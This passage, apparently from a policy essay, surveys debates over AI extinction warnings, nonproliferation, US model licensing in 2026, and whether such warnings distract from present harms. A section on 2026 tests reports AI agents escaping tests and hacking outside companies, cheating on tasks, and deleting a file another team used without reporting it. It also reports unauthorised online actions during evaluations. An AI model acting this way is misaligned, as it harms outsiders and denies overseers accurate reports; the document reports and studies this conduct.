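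Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. He pointed out this conflict of interest himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. By July 2025 he no longer thought reassurance would do much to slow the race. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejected the idea that all developers wish they could slow down, because too many of them want to race. If he is right, voluntary commitments will not be enough.

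### Why the careful should lead

If some actors are careful and others are not, the careful ones seem to have a duty to develop powerful AI first. A company that is a year ahead can spend six months on extra tests and still finish before its rivals. The same reasoning applies to countries. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that it matters a lot which countries lead, because AI could make them enormously powerful, but he feared that people overrated this concern compared with misalignment. Amodei gives it more weight, which is why he supports export controls on China.

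Everyone in the race can use this argument, including those who wrongly believe they are safer than their rivals. Suppose three laboratories are equally careful, and each would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it finished first. Each believes that the figure for its rivals is 15 per cent. At a normal pace each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each puts the overall risk at about 11.7 per cent. A laboratory that hurried alone would raise its own risk to 8 per cent but double its chance of winning, which on its own estimates would reduce the overall risk to about 10.3 per cent. All three therefore hurry, which leaves their chances of winning unchanged but raises the actual risk of catastrophe from 5 to 8 per cent.

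If the rivals really did have a 15 per cent chance, a laboratory that was the only one to hurry would have made the world safer. So the argument for a careful leader depends on a measure of who is careful that doesn't rely on laboratories' opinions of themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not divide developers into trustworthy and reckless ones, because they think nobody is careful enough to build a superintelligence safely. Theirs is the most pessimistic version of the extinction framing, and the warning in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies to every developer, including Anthropic. The division comes from people who hope that a sufficiently careful developer could succeed. A worldwide halt would still require trust in the governments enforcing it.

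### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control of it. They concede that nonproliferation would look appealing, and possibly necessary, to anyone who expects a superintelligence, since governments can monitor a few developers more easily than thousands.

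Critics doubt that governments could enforce restrictions on the spread of AI capabilities. Many organisations have already published their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training a leading model is small for a rich company or a state. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. As training becomes cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more data centres, and the restrictions would have to become harsher to have the same effect. These problems are a stronger objection to permanent restrictions than to temporary ones. Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability by a year could be worthwhile if people used the year to repair vulnerable software.

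Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that nonproliferation would concentrate power. Fewer companies would compete to supply AI, and only their employees would have the deep access that some safety research needs. Both this complaint and the one about enforcement could be correct. A rule that nobody obeyed could not create a monopoly, but a nonproliferation rule might stop honest competitors and have no effect on criminals.

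Their third objection is that relying on a few models creates single points of failure. They recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a flaw in one product exposed a large share of the world's computers. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI, and every model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets criminals shut down all the hospitals using it. The hospitals could all use the same model, or they could split equally between ten models with unrelated flaws.

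| | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model fails | 1% | about 10% |
| Hospitals lost when one model fails | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of losing all 100 hospitals | 1% | practically zero |
| Expected number of hospitals lost | 1 | 1 |

A health minister would choose ten models, because the country could cope with losing ten hospitals if one model failed. But if one failed model could kill everyone, ten models would mean ten chances of extinction, and the minister should want as few as possible. Whether to have few developers or many therefore depends on how far a single failure could spread. Narayanan and Kapoor think laws, organisations and other defences would limit the spread, while people who fear extinction think nothing would.

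Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation "a mindset, not just a policy intervention". Control over AI can lie with governments, model developers, companies that build products with the models, organisations that install those products, or users, and someone with this mindset puts it as near the start of that list as possible. A developer that distrusts its users might remove abilities that defenders need as much as attackers do, or let a chatbot read a person's search history to assess whether a request is innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such measures increase the danger they are supposed to reduce, because they give AI systems more information and more authority over people. They would place most defences further from the model. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can block a suspicious message whoever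 wrote it.

### A complaint from the accused

"Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world," Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company they founded. Mechanize aims to automate work and sells AI laboratories simulated workplaces for training agents. A halt to AI development could ruin their business, so they have a strong commercial interest in the book being wrong.

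Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares do not let good behaviour count as evidence. Millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely catch them plotting anything, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many different goals could lead a system to act in a friendly way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The point also applies to developers, because if years of harmless models prove almost nothing, a company once classed as reckless has no way to show otherwise.

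Barnett and colleagues also reject the sharp line between a time when developers can learn from mistakes and a time when they cannot. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can still find problems and correct them. As evidence that such correction works, they cite OpenAI, which made its models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it.

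Readers who replied to the essay objected that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from chatbots proves little. Barnett and colleagues had also dismissed examples of AI blackmail and cheating as humanlike behaviour rather than signs of alien motives. One reader answered that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues themselves divide people into camps when they describe their opponents' method as closer to theology than to science. Their argument is most persuasive as a demand that anyone who calls a developer dangerous should name something the developer could do to change that judgement.

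### Identity and conduct

Defenders of strict rules can accept that demand. They start by observing that developers differ. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four developers' leading models under identical conditions and found large differences. It proposed a common minimum standard made up of defences that some of the companies already use.

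A government can act on such differences without relying on anyone's reputation. In aviation, every pilot takes the same tests, and even an airline with an excellent reputation has to admit inspectors. A licence for AI could work the same way, or it could be a reward for companies that officials happen to trust.

| Decision | Judging by identity | Judging by conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who may release a model | Companies that officials trust | Any company whose model passes a published test |
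| Who gets early access | Partners that officials choose | Any organisation that meets a published security standard |
| What happens after an accident | The response depends on the company's standing | Every company faces the same kind of investigation |

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Companies' reports about themselves are a weaker basis for judging their conduct. After the AI incidents of summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use their models internally.

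### What the 2026 tests found

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked outside companies. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. A government that had restricted only developers with a reputation for recklessness would have missed Anthropic, whose chief executive is one of the industry's best-known advocates of caution.

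Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that a badly behaved system would fail in unimportant settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The incidents partly support this prediction, since tests revealed the failures. But the tests harmed, or could have harmed, outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

Researchers have also measured smaller kinds of misconduct. In December the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of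 runs in which each one cheated. These are some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
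| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so an official who approved of Google because of Neon would also have approved Flash. The name still gives some information, because the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. An official might use it to decide which company to inspect first, but would still need to do the inspection.

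A developer's nationality was not a reliable guide either. InternetUA reports that open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, along with open models from the American company Nvidia. The two models with the highest rates were closed models from American companies, so trusting every closed American model would have meant trusting both.

The tracker measures how often models cheat, not how much damage they could do. A powerful model that cheats in 1 per cent of runs could be more dangerous than a weak one that cheats in 60 per cent. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

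The same companies can also look worse on a different test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that both companies' agents also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. A regulator would therefore need to run several tests on each new model.

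### Who decides which models people may use?

The American government began to control access to advanced models in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company restricted access to it. David Sacks criticised this caution and contrasted it with OpenAI's openness. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* quotes him as saying that GPT-5.5 might be "the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use".

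On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme in which developers could let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. One clause specified that the order did not authorise any mandatory licence. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, models that reached certain benchmarks, probably classified ones, would count as "covered frontier models", and their developers would then work with the government and "select trusted partners".

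Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare, this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Axios reported in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to take them down.

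Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

Sacks said the government was responding to Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic said its competitors would have failed the same test, but Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company from its building. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had failed a test or was being targeted by officials hostile to it.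 Within two months, Sacks had criticised the company for being too restrictive with one model and too careless with another. Those criticisms could both be true, but they show that calling a developer "cautious" explains little.

The order also sorted people, including Anthropic's employees, by nationality. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

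The government let both models return on 1 July, but by then it was also controlling a competitor's release. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and it received permission for a general release in July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered whether Anthropic was a special case, and took the restriction on OpenAI as evidence that it was not. This weakens the claim that officials were only punishing Anthropic, and it made a voluntary programme look much more like a licensing system.

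*The Many Open Questions*, a later Lawfare article by Conner (2026), called the new arrangements "de facto licensing". Four months after the order, the government had still not published its framework, and nobody outside could be sure which models it covered. Conner made the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects that secret criteria allow favouritism. A president could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold up a model that competed with a company his family had invested in. These examples are hypothetical, and Conner's organisation is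 a political opponent of the administration. But Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, also called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Techdirt, citing Axios, wrote that the framework would reportedly leave out open models, although nobody can recall an open model after people download it.

These events are good evidence of what can happen when officials decide who may have AI without publishing their reasons, but weaker evidence that the extinction framing was responsible. The dispute was about cyberattacks, and Sacks, who defended the controls, dismisses warnings of doom. According to the government, the immediate cause was a demonstration by another company.

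Several critics wanted the government to keep some power to block models but change how officials use it. Rozenshtein called on Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed that the government be able to block models that failed an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Under the executive order, the National Security Agency sets the classified benchmark that determines which models the programme covers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead evaluation and that Congress define each agency's powers by statute.

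A misaligned system might behave well only while being tested, so regulators using tests of conduct would again have to rely partly on trust in the developer. This weakness matters most to people who fear extinction. Inspectors inside the company could reduce the need for trust by watching how it trains and uses its models.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". That model may come from another country. American officials can test a Chinese model after its release, but without an agreement that lets each country inspect the other's laboratories, they have much less evidence about the models that Chinese companies are still building. They may then have to judge those companies by their nationality.

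## Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

A government that spends its time deciding who may build the most powerful models may have less time to address the harm that ordinary models already cause. Critics of the extinction framing have made this complaint since 2023, and some think AI companies wanted governments to be distracted in this way.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies draw attention to disasters that have not happened, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril considers this strategy new, unlike that of several American cigarette companies, whose heads met in New York in December 1953 and decided to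 respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. An open letter then asked for a pause, but none of the executives who signed it paused. That September, von der Leyen repeated the statement on extinction and within seconds praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

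Other explanations fit the same sequence. ChatGPT had just made every kind of AI risk more newsworthy, and the open letter's own warnings included propaganda and lost jobs. The AI Act that came into force in August 2024 still banned some uses of AI and regulated others according to their risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that the Act does not directly address human extinction. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked. Extinction warnings could also distract people without anyone intending it, so the companies' motives do not show whether that happened.

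Extinction warnings could draw public concern, lawmakers' time or research money away from present harms. People can worry about both at once, but time or money spent on one cannot be spent on the other. However, the warnings could also increase interest in AI enough that lawmakers spend more time on present harms too. For example, a legislature might spend 20 hours a year on AI, 18 of them on present harms, and then 60 hours after a wave of extinction warnings, half of them on present harms. Critics of the warnings could point out that the share of time spent on present harms fell from 90 to 50 per cent, while defenders could point out that the time itself rose from 18 hours to 30.

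### What the headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test how extinction warnings affect public concern. One of four groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that participants would respond more to the content than to the writing.

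The first experiment, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately: how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. In June they put all three questions to another 4,800 Americans. These were the effects of the extinction headlines:

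| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
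| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four would pass the usual test by luck even if none were true, so the researchers adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

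The extinction headlines made people more inclined to believe AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their ratings of present harms. The only clear effect on those ratings was an increase in the first experiment. In the third experiment, every group rated present harms from AI as more likely than existential ones, and rated the impact of both about equally.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, where the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 points is therefore unlikely among Americans, though a small one is possible. The third experiment had no British participants, so it cannot rule out a different reaction in Britain.

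In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems. That is a fair reading of the experiments, but they cannot show what happens in a legislature. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee chair with limited time has to choose which ones to address.

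The experiments also controlled what people read, so nobody in the extinction group missed another story because of the warning. On a real front page, an extinction warning might replace a report about a faulty algorithm that stopped people's benefits, and fewer readers would then know to worry about it. The experiments also tested a few minutes of exposure to five headlines, not years of speeches and lobbying that reach lawmakers directly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves the effects on funding and regulation open.

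### What makes people act

People may worry about a danger without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. They therefore had to choose between dangers, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require.

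Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and a single one can change the result. One line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health.

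The test was campaign research. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and one of their colleagues works for the campaign agency Blue State. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation. Laws prompted by harm to children could require safety tests and independent audits, which they hope would also make a catastrophe less likely. They therefore advise people who fear extinction to talk about present harms, the reverse of the strategy Kayser-Bril describes.

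A message that mobilises people may not inform them accurately. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but they still recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner can reasonably want the message that gets people to sign a petition, but a health minister needs to know how many children are at risk.

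People can give a message a low score and still worry about the danger it describes. Polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues found about 60 per cent of people concerned about losing control of AI, and their own survey found 57 per cent concerned about its effect on jobs. Despite these similar levels of concern, jobs scored near the top of the message test and existential risk near the bottom. People may feel that a petition could protect their job but could do little to prevent extinction. The scores also show only how the messages compared with one another, and respondents did not have to sign a petition.

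The test did not measure whether hearing about extinction made people care less about jobs. But its results, and the Google searches that Trippenbach and colleagues examined, are some evidence against the idea that extinction has captured the public's attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but they remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide after the death of a 16-year-old in California. Search figures jump with the news, so they are only a rough guide to lasting concern.

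### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument may have more effect than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers of 89 people, about half of those who attended, who responded both before and after the event.

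In the surveys, people estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, of whom 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

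The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk.

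The study shows that an hour of argument can change some people's estimates, at least for that evening. It offers no evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, because its surveys included no questions about those harms. The question about priorities used the wording of the 2023 statement, which places extinction "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without giving up any other concern.

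### Does general worry carry over to everyday uses?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries were asked to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals differed in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

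People chose safety-first proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation-first ones about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It appeared in each area of use and in every country, although in China it was too small to rule out chance.

People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. This suggests that people who worry about AI in general also tend to support strict rules on its present uses, whereas the distraction claim implies the opposite. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not show anyone an extinction warning, and some people may see AI as risky because they fear for their jobs. The experiment therefore cannot show that extinction warnings increase support for such rules.

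### Lawmakers' time

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction claim into premises and test each one. One premise is that extinction warnings lead politicians to write laws about future AI instead of present harms. They counter that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks.

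Uuk and his co-authors conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but they accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer. Their evidence also comes from a few selected laws, which is weaker than a systematic count.

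In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) recorded every risk mentioned in reports by AI committees in 18 American states, nearly all published between 2023 and 2025. They then compared the results with the research documents behind the AI Risk Repository.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
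| Worse jobs and greater inequality | 41% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

None of the reports mentioned the danger at the centre of the extinction debate. If anything took attention away from present harms, it was enthusiasm for AI's benefits. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in different sectors, on a scale from 0 to 2. For government services, the benefits received 30 of a possible 36 points and the risks 21. No report mentioned any risks of AI in agriculture. However, a committee's report does not show how legislators later spent their time, and the comparison counts a passing mention the same as a whole chapter.

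Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found a similar pattern in six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included Amodei and Bengio, but Leach argues that other themes overshadowed present harms: huge future benefits, the inevitability of AI, and the need for American technology to prevail over China's. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned of extinction, told the senators that AI matching human abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach was looking for the industry's influence and did not count the minutes spent on each subject. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms were on the agenda.

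State AI laws also mostly concern present uses of the technology. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws that year by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots. Only Illinois was about to adopt a full safety law for frontier models. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up lobby group Engine, describes Illinois as the third state with such a law, after California and New York. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists the California and New York laws among 144 new AI laws in 2025. These counts probably understate how much attention legislators gave frontier models, because one disputed bill can take more of a legislature's time than a dozen uncontroversial ones.

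One development in 2026 looks more like what the critics feared. Brennen reports that broad protections against algorithmic discrimination almost completely collapsed, and that Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law. But a federal order offers a more direct explanation than extinction warnings. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and named child safety and data centres among the subjects states could still regulate. States then passed many laws on both. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced their choice, although both subjects were already attracting attention.

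The extinction framing more obviously influenced the international summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of local air pollution. This is a reasonable defence of one summit, but it would be less convincing if national governments had then copied its priorities.

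Researchers could test the claim better with existing data. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, each scored on how fully it covers 24 kinds of risk. Researchers could compare how fully documents from before and after the spring of 2023 cover discrimination. They would still have to separate the effect of the extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT, which had appeared months earlier.

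### Research money

The evidence on funding is thin and consists mainly of individual gifts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. Groups that work on present harms receive much smaller sums. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

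The difference in size does not show that one cause took money from the other, because a donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have given the money to something unrelated to AI. The Ford Foundation's grant came three months after the statement on extinction, yet it was more than twice the foundation's previous grant to the same group. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

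These gifts are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding. They do not show how much the same groups would have received if nobody had warned of extinction, or how many young researchers chose to study runaway AI instead of biased hiring software. To find out, someone would have to follow donors and universities for several years and see what they cut when they began to pay for research on extinction risk.

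## Has the framing polarised AI policy?

Some critics also blame extinction warnings for splitting the AI policy debate into hostile camps. Polls and voting records can show whether people or parties have moved apart on AI, but not, on their own, whether the warnings caused it, because industry lobbying, a new president and much stronger AI models all arrived in the same few years.

If the warnings caused the divisions, those divisions should have grown after the spring of 2023, when the warnings became common, and should be widest on questions about extinction or loss of control.

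### How early agreement narrowed

American state legislators had begun to divide over AI before the risk of human extinction from AI became a common political topic. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this early period in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), using a survey and four case studies. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also traced the hearings, debates and votes on AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022.

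Legislators in both parties gave similar answers to general questions. About 65 per cent wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose between two statements, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest thought the risks would be fairly easy to address. They differed more about methods, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans favouring formal government regulation. They also differed about particular uses, such as policing, where 51 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

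The response rate was about 2 per cent, and legislators who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it. The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a party gap of less than about 18 points could easily be due to chance. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the parties disagreed about methods, but it cannot show that they agreed closely on anything.

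From the case studies, Jacobson and colleagues identified four features of a proposal that can divide legislators by party:

| Feature | Where the parties mostly agreed | Where they divided |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Idaho, 2019: nobody could inspect the software that assessed defendants | Colorado, 2021: insurers' software might discriminate by race |
| Policy tool | Illinois, 2019: employers had to tell applicants that AI would review their video interviews | Illinois, 2021: some employers had to report the race of applicants and new staff |
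| People who took part | Colorado, 2022: six academics supported limits on facial recognition | Colorado, 2021: insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups |
| Existing policy area | Colorado, 2022: schools as well as policing | Colorado, 2021: insurance |

The Idaho case shows how much the definition of a problem can matter. Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. His original version required proof that the software was free from bias, and supporters warned that the software could discriminate by race. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyer called the problem theoretical. Supporters then argued that the public should be able to see how the software worked, whatever anyone thought about bias. Chaney's colleagues removed the requirement about bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

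The trade association for bail insurers had helped draft it. The insurers might have opposed regulation, but they wanted more of it because software that let more defendants go home without bail threatened their business.

Agreement became harder as legislators linked AI to issues where the parties already had fixed positions, such as racial discrimination. Legislators also moved from requiring notices to requiring data and tests, and AI developers learned to lobby. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was shallow. Democrats might have voted for a weak rule as a first step towards a strong one, and Republicans to prevent a strong one.

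The study did not examine extinction warnings, and its findings could be used to predict either more cooperation or more division in response to them. Legislators cooperated more easily when a bill presented AI as a new problem with unknown consequences, and extinction by AI is a new problem that neither party had claimed. But people who fear extinction often want licences, inspections or a halt, and the parties were clearly divided over formal regulation. Extinction warnings cannot explain the 2021 votes in Illinois and Colorado, which came two years before the one-sentence statement.

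Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their case studies would not include a bill that died because the parties could not agree.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 both warned of catastrophe and proposed formal regulation. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee them. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have taken legal action if a developer's models caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

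Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, mostly talked about people misusing AI. He told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that large models could make it easier to shut down the power grid or build a chemical weapon, and added, "It's not science fiction at all." But one of the bill's co-sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation that had published the statement on extinction. In a California State Senate press release, the co-sponsor's lawyer Nathan Calvin warned that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly".

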